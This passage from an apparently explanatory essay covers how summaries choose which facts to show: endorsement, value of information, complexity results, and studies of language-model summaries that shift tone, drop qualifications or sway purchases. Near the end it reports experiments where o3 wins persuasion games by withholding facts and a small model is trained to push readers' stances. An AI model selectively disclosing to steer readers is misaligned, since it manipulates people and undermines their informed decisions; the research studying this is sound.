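The doctor has to guess what the unconscious patient wants because she can't say, but most readers of summaries can be asked. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who is away from his office. The colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but he would resent it if you took it without asking.

A reviewer might feel the same about a writer who decides for her that she doesn't need the pass counts, even if she might have agreed to leave them out if asked. For cases like the colleague's, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want someone to do to the actual person, given what that person is like. The colleague's adviser, knowing that he minds others deciding for him, would tell you to ask first. Hypothetical endorsement can therefore require the writer to get the reader's actual endorsement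 when that is easy.

The writer can't ask the reader about every fact, since she would have to read the record to answer. But he can ask her once about the rule, including whether she wants failures before passes and whether he should leave out a reassuring fact if it tends to mislead her. If she agrees to the omission, she has chosen the one-sided page herself, like a person who keeps chocolate out of her own office. Enoch thinks some autonomy is missing even then, but that nudging oneself is typically not wrong at all, and that the same is true of many nudges that people know about and consent to.

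The question put to the hypothetical reader needs careful wording to avoid the earlier problem involving Thomas. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Shall I put the most useful facts first?", and that answer would permit almost any selection.

A reader may ask for an ordering that her informed self would reject. Suppose she asks for pass counts at the top. The writer can tell her that pass counts have misled other reviewers, and he can put the double charges on the next line. But if he puts the double charges first, he can't claim to be respecting her choice, even if she would thank him later.

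Correcting an obvious slip is different. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have written a wrong note, and correcting her score may respect what she decided. Similarly, if the reviewer asks for "test passes" but plainly means failures, the writer can reasonably give her those. The writer loses that justification once she has insisted that she meant what she wrote.

### Facts that change no decision

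Readers may want a fact even if it won't affect what they do. Suppose the payment record shows that a manager learned of the double charges three weeks ago and told the engineers not to report them. The reviewer will hold the update anyway. If her only decision is whether to approve it, this fact doesn't improve her decision, and the time spent reading it lowers her payoff by 0.5. Ranking by decision relevance would leave the fact out, but most reviewers would be angry to discover the omission.

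Part of the problem is again that the writer has listed too few decisions. The reviewer might report the manager, or stop trusting his assurances, and a longer list would give the fact some value. But she might want to know even if the manager had left the company and nobody could do anything about it. To allow for this, an informed reader can rank pages by

*V*(*S*) − *c*(*S*) + *k*(*S*),

where *k*(*S*) is what knowing the facts in *S* is worth to her apart from any decision. If knowing about the manager is worth 2 to her, the line gains 1.5 and belongs on the page.

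The difference between the two standards matters most when the writer is someone the reader might hold to account. A team that summarises its own work could truthfully say that its earlier concealment has no bearing on whether the update is safe. If approval were the only listed decision, the decision-relevance standard would allow that excuse, but an informed reviewer wouldn't accept it.

The value of knowing can also be negative. Suppose the record includes the fact that an update the reviewer approved last year emptied a customer's account just before his rent was due. She can't undo it, and learning about it would distress her by 3. If the fact doesn't affect her present decision, including it leaves her 3.5 worse off. If it would improve that decision by 5, it should still be included, because she gains 1.5 overall. This is consistent with the proof that free information never has negative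 value, which covers only what the reader gains or loses from her decision.

However, whether the writer may leave something out depends on more than distress. Enoch imagines that doctors have already given transfusions to two unconscious patients, the Christian Scientist and a man who is terrified of needles. Both would be very upset to find out, and neither has any decision left to make. He thinks it would be much worse to hide the transfusion from the Christian Scientist. Her religion is part of who she is, whereas the man may see his fear as something that just happens to him and want to be rid of it. A score based only on decisions and distress could be the same for both patients.

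A reader may also prefer not to know something because she would then be accountable for it. If the reviewer would rather not hear about the customer and his rent, the writer might be able to spare her. But if she would rather not hear that the new update charges people twice, the customers also have a claim on what she is told, and her endorsement can't waive that claim.

Finding out which facts she wants to avoid takes some care, because asking can reveal them. If the writer asks only when a past approval has had bad consequences, she will know about them as soon as he asks whether she wants to hear about consequences. He should ask before either of them has seen the record.

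## When can each standard be computed?

A writer applying one of the three standards can get stuck because there are too many possible pages or records to work through, or because the calculation needs something the writer doesn't know about the reader, such as how much she would lose by approving a faulty update. A faster computer helps only with the first problem. For the second, the writer can ask the reader.

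The number of possible pages grows quickly with page length. From 2,000 test results, the payment writer could make about 1.3 billion different three-line pages and about 265 trillion five-line pages. A computer that scored a million pages a second would need 22 minutes to score all the three-line pages and more than eight years to score the five-line ones. Some versions of the problem have a shortcut that avoids scoring every page, but others almost certainly don't.

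### Three grades of difficulty

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They grade harder problems by comparing them with questions about a long logical formula whose variables can each be true or false:

- An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as finding out whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true.
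- A *#P-complete* problem is as hard as counting the settings that make the formula true.
- An *NP^PP-complete* problem is as hard as finding out whether some setting of half the variables makes the formula true for most settings of the other half.

Most computer scientists expect that none of these problems has an efficient method, and that the last kind is much harder than the first, but nobody has proved this. The results below assume at most the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method. They concern the worst case, so a writer with a short or simple record may have no trouble.

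### Choosing before the results are known

A company that designs a summary template has to choose the facts before it knows what they will show. Krause and Guestrin found in 2009 that the difficulty of this choice depends on how the facts are related.

The easiest case is a chain, where each fact depends directly only on its neighbours. Hourly temperatures roughly fit this pattern. Once the 4 p.m. reading is known, the morning readings add no information about the evening, so a program can split the day there and score the two parts separately. The program solves short stretches first and reuses the answers, which lets it find the best *B* of *n* readings in roughly *n*³*B*/6 calculations. It needs about 28,000 calculations to choose 12 of a day's 24 readings, even though there are 2.7 million possible sets of 12.

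Krause and Guestrin tried this on temperature sensors in a laboratory. When the program could pick fewer than about half of the readings, the best set reduced uncertainty by several per cent more than the greedy method's set. With more readings, the two sets were almost identical.

Few records are chains, and the payment record is closer to a star, in which one hidden condition (whether the update is faulty) affects many test results that are otherwise independent. Statisticians call this a Naive Bayes model. To find the value of a set of tests, the writer has to average over every possible combination of results. Twenty pass-or-fail tests have about a million combinations, and for 2,000 tests the number has 603 digits.

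If the tests are interchangeable, the writer can count the passes. But Krause and Guestrin proved that no such shortcut works in general. Evaluating the value of information is #P-complete even in Naive Bayes models, where the hidden condition can have more than two values. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can even get within a fixed factor of the right answer.

The writer can still get an approximate answer by simulating records and averaging over them. The payment reviewer's expected payoff from her best action is always between 0 and 10. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 simulated records are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the average is within 0.1 of the true value, however many tests there are. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the simulation can't reliably distinguish a fact worth 0.001 from a worthless one. That precision is usually enough for choosing the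 top line of a page.

Choosing the best set is harder than scoring one. Krause and Guestrin proved that it is NP^PP-complete on polytrees, which are networks where a fact may have several causes but the links never form a loop. NP^PP covers problems like this one, where the writer has to search for a good choice and do a large count to check each candidate. Even two chains that influence each other, such as the readings from two nearby sensors, make the problem this hard.

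### What the greedy method can promise

A writer who can't find the best page may use the greedy method to find a good one, but the method's guarantee of about 63 per cent of the best possible score holds only for some objectives. Krause and Guestrin identified two of them in 2005.

| What the writer tries to maximise | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| How unpredictable the chosen facts are | Yes |
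| How much the facts reduce uncertainty about the truth | Yes, if they are independent once the truth is fixed |
| How much the facts improve the reader's decision | No, because it lacks diminishing returns |

The first objective is a poor guide for a summary. In a building, it tends to put sensors along the outer edge, where their readings are hard to predict from one another but part of each sensor's range is wasted. On the payment page, it would rank the update's serial number above the heavy-load test, because a serial number is very hard to predict.

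The guarantee is somewhat better for short pages, at 1 − (1 − 1/*L*)^*L* for a page of *L* lines, or about 70 per cent for three lines. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent for pages of every length.

Lines also differ in how long they take to read. If the limit is on total reading time, the program can keep the 63 per cent guarantee by trying every set of three facts as a starting point and completing each one greedily. The work then grows with the fifth power of the number of facts instead of the square, so 40 facts take about 100 million steps instead of 1,600. A faster version guarantees about 32 per cent.

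The guarantee is also useful for checking a page that an editor chose by another method, even if she doesn't explain the method. If her page reduces uncertainty 90 per cent as much as the greedy page does, it achieves at least 57 per cent of the reduction that the best page would.

### Choosing from a finished record

A writer who already has the results can skip the averaging, which is the #P-complete step, and calculate the value of revealing for each possible page. This calculation is quick for a naive reader in a Naive Bayes model, so the only remaining difficulty is the number of possible pages.

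When the reader is naive and the page is short, Guo and Spiess try every possible page. With 40 facts and room for up to three, there are 10,701 possible pages: one empty, 40 with one fact, 780 with two and 9,880 with three. This search is efficient as long as the maximum number of facts on a page stays fixed. With room for up to ten, there would be about 1.2 billion pages.

Sometimes the writer can choose which facts to show without searching through possible selections. Suppose the reader must approve or hold an update, and the facts are independent of one another among faulty updates and among sound ones. If the full record favours holding, the writer can rank the facts by how strongly each points to a fault and show the strongest. If those don't persuade a naive reader to hold, no other page of that length will. However, the security officer used this same method when he showed only the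 double charges.

If the reader needs accurate estimates of many facts, the writer needs another shortcut. The greedy method, which adds a line only when it helps, can fail here too. For the earlier update with neither a database fault nor a login fault, either line alone makes the naive reader's estimates worse. The method therefore leaves the page empty, even though the page has room for both lines and together they would remove all her error.

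The surprise rule, which shows the facts furthest from their averages, is much faster because it only requires sorting the list. Guo and Spiess prove that it is close to the best rule when the facts are almost unrelated. With 40 yes-or-no facts and room to show three, its average loss is within 0.15 of the lowest possible if learning any three facts never changes the expected value of another by more than 0.001. If the change can be as large as 0.01, the guarantee is only that the loss is within 1.5 of the lowest possible. This means little, because showing no facts would give an average loss of only 3.6 if each fact were true a tenth of the time.

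### When the reader knows the rule

The writer can deal with one record at a time if the reader is naive, but not if the reader is sophisticated, because what such a reader infers from a page depends on all the other records that would have produced the same page. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even if every page shows just one fact.

Their proof starts from a clustering problem that other researchers had already shown to be NP-hard. Suppose someone has 100 points, each with many coordinates, and wants to split them into two groups so that the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their groups is as small as possible. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to split them. Guo and Spiess turn this into a problem about choosing facts:

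1. Each point becomes a possible record. The reader has to guess where the point is, and she loses the square of the distance between her guess and the point.
2. Each record has nine yes-or-no facts, and the page has room for one. The writer can therefore produce 19 different pages, because each fact can appear as a yes or a no and the page can also be empty.
3. There are also 17 decoy records. Each one calls for a different action, and the reader loses a huge amount if she gets it wrong, so a decoy can't share its page with any other record.
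4. The decoys use up 17 pages, which leaves two for the 100 points. A sophisticated reader who sees one of those pages guesses the centre of the group that shares it. The best rule is therefore the best way to split the points.

An efficient way to find the best rule would also solve the clustering problem efficiently. The writer and the reader want the same thing in this proof, so the difficulty doesn't come from a conflict between them.

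If the reader has unlimited time, the best rule is to show her everything, which takes no calculation. The problem is also easy for some readers with limited time. If the possible cases lie along a scale and the best labels group neighbouring ones, as they did for the seller who had to name a price, the writer only has to place the dividing lines. Dughmi and colleagues give an efficient method that builds the best grouping from shorter stretches of the scale, much like the method for chains.

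### When the writer wants a particular decision

In the pricing example, the intermediary who wants more people to get the item has a harder task than one who wants to help the seller. Dughmi and colleagues' best efficient method guarantees about 32 per cent of the optimal result with two labels, rising towards 63 per cent as the number of labels grows. They didn't prove that a better efficient method is impossible.

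For persuasion in general, if a writer has a limited number of messages, it is NP-hard to find a rule that guarantees him any fixed share of his best possible payoff, however small. Particular cases can still be solved or approximated. Gradwohl and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best rule for a shop whose products all look alike to the customer beforehand. For products that differ but are independent of one another, they guarantee the shop at least 37.5 per cent of its best payoff with two possible recommendations, provided the customer also has a safe alternative that looks as good as any of the products.

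Many writers must show real evidence, so they can't send just any message they like. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies how hard it is to find the best rule in this case. Each possible record allows certain pieces of evidence, the writer shows one of them, and the reader accepts or rejects. The writer wants the reader to accept regardless of the record, and the reader wants to make the right decision. Either of them may set the rule in advance.

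If the writer sets the rule, it is NP-hard to guarantee him a payoff within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of his best, for any positive ε, where *n* is the number of possible records. An efficient method may therefore fall short of his best payoff by a factor of almost *n*.

If the reader sets the rule, she can always be right at least half the time by ignoring the writer and giving whichever answer is right more often. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee her noticeably more than half of what the best rule would achieve, so in the worst case a rule she could find efficiently may be hardly better than ignoring the writer.

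If some piece of evidence is available whatever the record contains, the writer's best rule becomes efficient to compute, while the reader's stays as hard as before. Hoefer and colleagues give silence as an example of such evidence. Most summaries meet this condition, since a writer can nearly always leave a fact out. A writer who wants to steer the reader may therefore find his best rule easily even when the reader can't find her best defence.

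She can do better by changing what evidence she accepts. Her best rule is efficient to compute if every record that deserves acceptance has one piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any undeserving record that could show this piece could also show all the deserving record's other evidence. A company could aim for this by requiring a standard test that is harder to pass than any test a team might prefer to report. If no record allows more than two pieces of evidence, an efficient method gets her at least 91 per cent of the best result.

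### When the writer doesn't know the reader's aims

All of these calculations need the reader's payoffs. A writer who doesn't know them can minimise the squared error in the reader's estimates. This guards the reader against the worst possible weights on the facts, if the reader's loss is the square of the error in a weighted sum of those estimates and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1.

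If the page leaves a reader wrong by 0.3 about one fact and 0.4 about another, the weights that give her the largest loss are 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the errors. Her loss is then (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4)² = 0.25, which equals 0.3² + 0.4². Guo and Spiess show that the worst-case loss always equals the sum of the squared errors.

One weakness of this method is that its results depend on the units. If the record gives a delay in minutes instead of hours, the error becomes 60 times as large, and the delay can displace all the other facts. The writer has to put the facts on a common scale first, and choosing that scale requires judging what matters to the reader.

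For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an update is faulty, the writer can instead compare facts across all possible aims. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use the fact that any decision that depends on the answer can be broken down into simple choices, each switching at one probability. If one fact is at least as useful as another for every such choice, it is at least as useful to every reader.

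Neither of the payment tests passes this check, but the writer still learns from doing it what she needs to find out. In the table, the gain from approving a sound update stays at 10, while the loss from approving a faulty one varies.

| Loss from a faulty update | Value of the pass count | Value of the heavy-load test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
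| 180 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The pass count is the better choice if the reader's loss is below 90, and the heavy-load test is better if it is above 90. At exactly 90, a reader who has seen nothing is undecided between approving and holding. The writer therefore needs to know only which of the two she would choose before reading, not the size of her loss.

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that one reader values every possible piece of information more than another does only if she in effect faces the other reader's decision plus a separate one of her own. A bigger loss from the same mistake isn't enough. Suppose a test lowers the chance of a fault from 10 to 7 per cent five times in six, and otherwise raises it to 25 per cent. It is worth 0.42 to the payment reviewer, who loses 40 from a faulty update, but nothing to the bank reviewer, who loses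 150 and would hold the update even at 7 per cent.

The same result helps a writer who isn't sure how many decisions a reader faces. If the decisions are separate and their payoffs add up, a fact's total value is the sum of its values for each decision, so listing one more decision can never lower it.

### Asking the reader

Often the simplest solution is to ask. A writer can calculate the value of a question in the same way as the value of a fact. Suppose she has room for one test result and doesn't know whether the page will go to the payment reviewer or the bank reviewer, who are equally likely. The heavy-load test is worth 1.8 on average and the pass count 1.775. If she asked first, she could choose the better fact for whichever reviewer gets the page, which would be worth 1.925 on average, so the question is worth 0.125. She should ask if answering takes effort worth 0.1, but not if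 it takes 0.2, unless she can use the answer again for later summaries.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into AI agents. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates the likely answers to each possible question, and asks the best one only if the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from 2025, on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online.

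The new rule matched or beat the best of the comparison agents in 18 of 20 conditions. Those agents, tuned for each task, asked a fixed number of questions or stopped once their confidence was high enough. On a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, the new rule's largest lead was 1.36 points, when each question carried a penalty of 0.05.

The new rule did worse when the penalty for asking a question was larger. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't lose on average by following this rule, since it could always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for animals. The agents also chose from questions written in advance, whereas a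 writer would have to think of the questions herself.

### When the writer doesn't know what the reader already knows

A fact that would be valuable to a stranger may be useless to a reader who has already taken it into account. The writer can't see what she has already considered, but past decisions give some indication. Guo and colleagues reason that any information people use should show up in how their decisions vary from case to case. They define the *complementary value* of a fact as the best payoff anyone could get using both the past decisions and the fact, minus the best payoff using the decisions alone.

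To estimate a fact's decision relevance, the writer needs a set of past cases with people's decisions and the true outcomes. One statistical model predicts the outcome from the decisions alone, and another predicts it from the decisions and the fact. The writer finds the best action under each model and compares the average payoffs.

Suppose the company's records show that reviewers, before they see any summary, approve whenever the pass count is good and hold whenever it is bad. The pass count then has a complementary value of 0. The heavy-load test has a complementary value of 0.225, the amount it adds once the pass count is known. The heavy-load test should therefore go first, although the pass count would be worth more to someone who knew neither result.

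Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction. Everyone saw six features of each house, two of them disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI system used all six features, the other used only the four that people understood, and the two were about equally accurate. The six-feature system reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the four-feature system by 5.96, with overlapping margins of error.

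Some participants saw highlights on the features that gave the AI system information people weren't already using. With the first system, error fell by 6.94 points with highlights, compared with 5.88 with a standard explanation and 5.96 with no explanation. With the second system, which had little to add, error fell by only 5.31 points with highlights. So highlighting seems to help only when the system has new information to add. All six features stayed on the screen, so the experiment tested emphasis and not omission.

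The measure is a limited guide to any one reader. It describes the people whose decisions are in the data, and the reader may know more or less than they did. It also gives the most anyone could gain from a fact, but the reader may not know how to use it.

### Working out what an informed reader would endorse

A writer can calculate hypothetical endorsement under three conditions. The record must be finite, so that being fully informed has a definite meaning. The reader's aims must stay the same as she learns more, so that there is only one informed reader to consult. The writer needs a model of what the actual reader will do with each page. For a naive reader, the writer then searches through short pages as before, but also calculates how much the reader gains from each page by knowing the facts for their own sake.

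The payment record case can meet all three conditions. The case of a patient choosing an operation may not meet the first, if part of what matters is how it feels to live with the result. The case of the reviewer who changed her mind about the loss after reading customers' letters didn't meet the second. In such cases there may be no single answer to calculate, but the writer can still find out how real people respond to the full record.

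One way to measure how a page affects decisions is to give one group of readers the full record and plenty of time, give another group only the page, and compare what they decide. Suppose 85 of 100 reviewers with the full record hold the update, but only 20 of 100 do when their page gives just the pass count. Judged on the full record, approving is worth −2 and holding is worth 0, so the first group averages −0.3 and the second averages −1.6, which is 1.3 worse per reader.

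With 100 readers per group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 770 readers per group. Reading the full record might take each reader a day, so this would be practical for a company only as an occasional check of its selection rule on a sample of past records.

Matching decisions don't prove endorsement, since the security officer's page would produce them too. The company should therefore ask both groups how likely they think a fault is, which would expose the false belief his page creates. It can also ask the informed group which page they would have wanted.

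Equal totals can also hide mistakes. If the page leads ten people who would otherwise have held to approve, and ten others to do the opposite, the two groups will still have the same totals. The company can detect this by showing some people the page and then the full record, and counting how many change their minds. The count will probably be too low, because people tend to stick to a decision they have already made.

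If the company later learns which updates were faulty, it can run an easier check that doesn't require anyone to read the full record. The check estimates the complementary value of the omitted facts, given the decisions people made after reading the page. A high value means the page left out something its readers could have used, but it doesn't show whether they would have minded the omission.

| Standard and situation | What the writer needs to know | How hard the calculation is |
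|---|---|---|
| Decision relevance, before the results are known | The reader's payoffs and beliefs, and how likely each result is | Efficient on chains; #P-complete to evaluate in Naive Bayes models; NP^PP-complete to choose the best set on polytrees |
| Decision relevance, with a finished record and a naive reader | The same, plus the record | Efficient for short pages, by trying them all |
| Reader-optimality, with unlimited attention | Nothing about the reader | None, because the best rule is to show everything |
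| Reader-optimality, with limited attention and a naive reader | The reader's payoffs and beliefs | Efficient for short pages, one record at a time |
| Reader-optimality, with limited attention and a sophisticated reader | The same, plus every possible record and its probability | NP-hard even with one fact per page |
| Hypothetical endorsement, with a finite record, stable aims and a naive reader | The reader's payoffs and beliefs, plus what she wants to know for its own sake | Efficient for short pages |
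| Hypothetical endorsement, with changing aims or an open-ended record | How real readers respond to the full record | No general calculation; a sample of informed readers can stand in |

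## How do the facts that AI systems select measure up?

Researchers have begun to compare what people decide after reading a language model's summary with what they decide after reading the full record. In some experiments the model only had to summarise a text, and in others it had to persuade someone.

### What models change when they summarise

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, to see whether the tone changed. They also cut each text into thirds and scored how closely the summary matched each third in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its score for the first third was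 more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third.

| Model | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Opening favoured: reviews | Opening favoured: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
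| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |

On average, the tone changed in 26 per cent of summaries, and 10 per cent favoured the opening. The two newest models, Gemma 3 and a Qwen3 model from July 2025, favoured the opening most. None of the six models was among the strongest even in 2025, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

A change of tone isn't always a fault, though. One review of a Samsung tablet first calls it fun and useful, but ends with the owner returning it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept some of the praise but was mostly about the storage, the battery and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a change. But a shopper would probably find the return more useful than anything else in the review. A summary that keeps the tone can also be unhelpful if it omits the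 one complaint that would have changed her mind.

A peer reviewer similarly objected to Alessa and colleagues that emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgement. The reviewer added that, without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review summary should keep the original writer's judgement, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor handling the paper accepted the point about reviews but not the one about interviews, writing, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

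These measurements show that the models often change the emphasis without being asked, but they don't directly test any of the three standards. Telling the models to preserve the emphasis may not help. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers told Llama-3-8B to cover every part of a review and keep its tone. The share of summaries with a changed tone went from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent, and the share favouring the opening rose from 7.0 to 22.9 per cent.

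### From a changed tone to a changed purchase

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether such changes affect what people buy. Participants read either original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or a model's positive summaries of them. They chose the product about 84 per cent of the time after reading a summary and 52 per cent after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more after reading a summary.

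The full record in this experiment is a single review, so the experiment does compare decisions based on an AI summary with decisions based on the full record. The summaries changed at least 32 of every 100 decisions, and more if some people changed their minds in the opposite direction. We can't tell whether the summaries made the decisions worse, because people only said what they would buy, and we don't know whether they would have been happy with the products.

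The effect of a typical summary is probably much smaller. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and the researchers picked examples with extreme changes of tone. For the four models in the earlier version of the paper, only about 4 per cent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Even if all of those were as extreme as the examples in the experiment, they would add only about 0.04 × 32 = 1.3 purchases per 100 summaries. Between 7 and 23 per cent of the models' summaries did the reverse, making a positive review neutral or negative, but the buying experiment didn't cover that case.

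Amazon's AI summaries each cover many reviews, so they need a rule for choosing among them. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that these summaries favour themes that many reviews share, and so give too much weight to fake reviews, which resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on signs that a product is less likely to have fake reviews.

Ranking review themes by how often they occur could serve a reader badly even if every review were genuine and nobody had a motive to mislead her. Suppose 200 of a heater's 500 reviews mention quick delivery and five mention that it overheated. This rule would put delivery first, although the overheating is much more likely to change a buyer's decision.

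### Missing qualifications

Tone is a rough measure of what a summary leaves out. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked specifically for the loss of details that limit how far a finding applies. For example, a trial might find that a drug worked in adults under 50, and a summary might report only that the drug works.

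Researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Most of the models described findings more broadly than the original texts did, even when they were told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

This study did include human summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. If a fifth of human summaries had this fault, for instance, about 55 per cent of the models' summaries would have it. So the objection that people might do just as badly doesn't apply here, at least for the models of early 2025.

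Whether a missing detail matters still depends on the reader. A doctor treating a 30-year-old would prescribe the drug with or without the words "in adults under 50", so they have no value for her. If her patient were 75, the words could reverse her decision. A writer who doesn't know the patient's age can ask which rule serves such doctors best. Suppose reading the extra words takes effort worth 0.1, and one doctor in ten has an older patient, for whom the words would prevent a loss of 5. Always including them then gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per doctor on average. Peters and Chin-Yee compared texts, so their results can't show how often readers face a decision that such a detail could change.

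### Where the summary appears

Two experiments tested how readers respond when researchers control what an AI summary emphasises. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the rest had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

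Readers' attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average reader to about the 60th percentile of people who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

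The two versions moved readers in opposite directions, so at least one must have moved its readers further from the average attitude that full information would have produced. We can't tell from the experiment which one did, because nobody received the full evidence on each topic.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, went further by also showing people some of the underlying material. In their experiment, 278 people each rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they hadn't seen. The researchers rewrote Amazon's summaries from spring 2025 so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

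The table shows how far a summary moved people's attitudes in the direction it leaned. The figures come from Wang and colleagues' statistical model and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

The order made much less difference to the influence of the reviews. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people also moved further towards the reviews. Reading the reviews can therefore correct much of a misleading first impression, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

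Readers may not notice this influence. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases, although it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent. This is a problem for testing endorsement by asking people whether a summary misled them, because readers who don't realise that it changed their ratings have no reason to object to it.

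The four reviews are only a small part of the full record, and the researchers chose them to be all positive or all negative, so the final ratings can't be used as a benchmark for what an informed buyer would think. The experiment shows that order matters, which is a reason to choose carefully what comes first, but it doesn't show which fact should come first.

### Models that have to leave facts out to win

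*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader who tells the listener everything always loses. The persuader has to get the listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener starts with five.

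Suppose the listener wants more of all three. She scores each proposal by adding 1 for every good effect she knows about and subtracting 1 for every bad one. The persuader wants her to choose A.

| What the listener knows | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts she starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
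| All nine facts, including two more in favour of B | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Every game follows this pattern, though the numbers vary. When the persuader wins, the selection fails the standard of reader-optimality, because full disclosure would have led the listener to a proposal she likes better. If she were informed, she wouldn't endorse her choice either. She still gains something in this example, because the persuader moves her from a proposal worth 0 to one worth 1, judged on all nine facts. Anyone who compared the selection only with silence would think it had helped her, and would miss the further point she could have gained from B.

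In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, with 124 people in the role of persuader. The listener was a simple program that took every fact at face value.

| What the persuader can see | Games won by o3 | Games won by people |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener knows and wants | 65% | 22% |
| Neither, unless the persuader asks | 6% | 29% |

When o3 had to find out about the listener, it asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 per game compared with 2.5), which is a mistake when winning depends on withholding some. The result suggests that the danger to a reader depends partly on what the writer knows about her. An assistant that has read her messages for a year is closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

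In the second experiment, however, people played the listener, using preferences that the researchers assigned to them. Even when o3 couldn't see those preferences, it won 51 per cent of games, compared with 34 per cent for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on rhetoric, which has no effect on a program that responds only to facts. People may also volunteer more about themselves than the program did. Listeners could earn $1 whenever they made the best choice, and their average bonus was $0.09.

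These figures come from 184 of the researchers' 413 games. They dropped 182 games because the listener's first choice didn't fit her assigned preferences, so the results describe people who understood the task. In a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs, o3 again outperformed human persuaders. But in all three experiments, the researchers had told o3 what to aim for. The results are evidence of what it can do, but they don't show how it would select facts if someone simply asked for a summary.

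### Training a model to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their tests on the same theory as the prosecutor example, in which a writer chooses what to reveal to a rational reader. One language model tried to increase support for a claim taken from online debates or other collections, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the reader and chose one of seven stances. The models tested as writers included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released by early 2025. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved the reader further.

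Cheng and You then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by rewarding it whenever the simulated reader's stance moved in the intended direction. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other simulated readers. So a company wouldn't need a leading model to produce summaries that push readers towards a decision.

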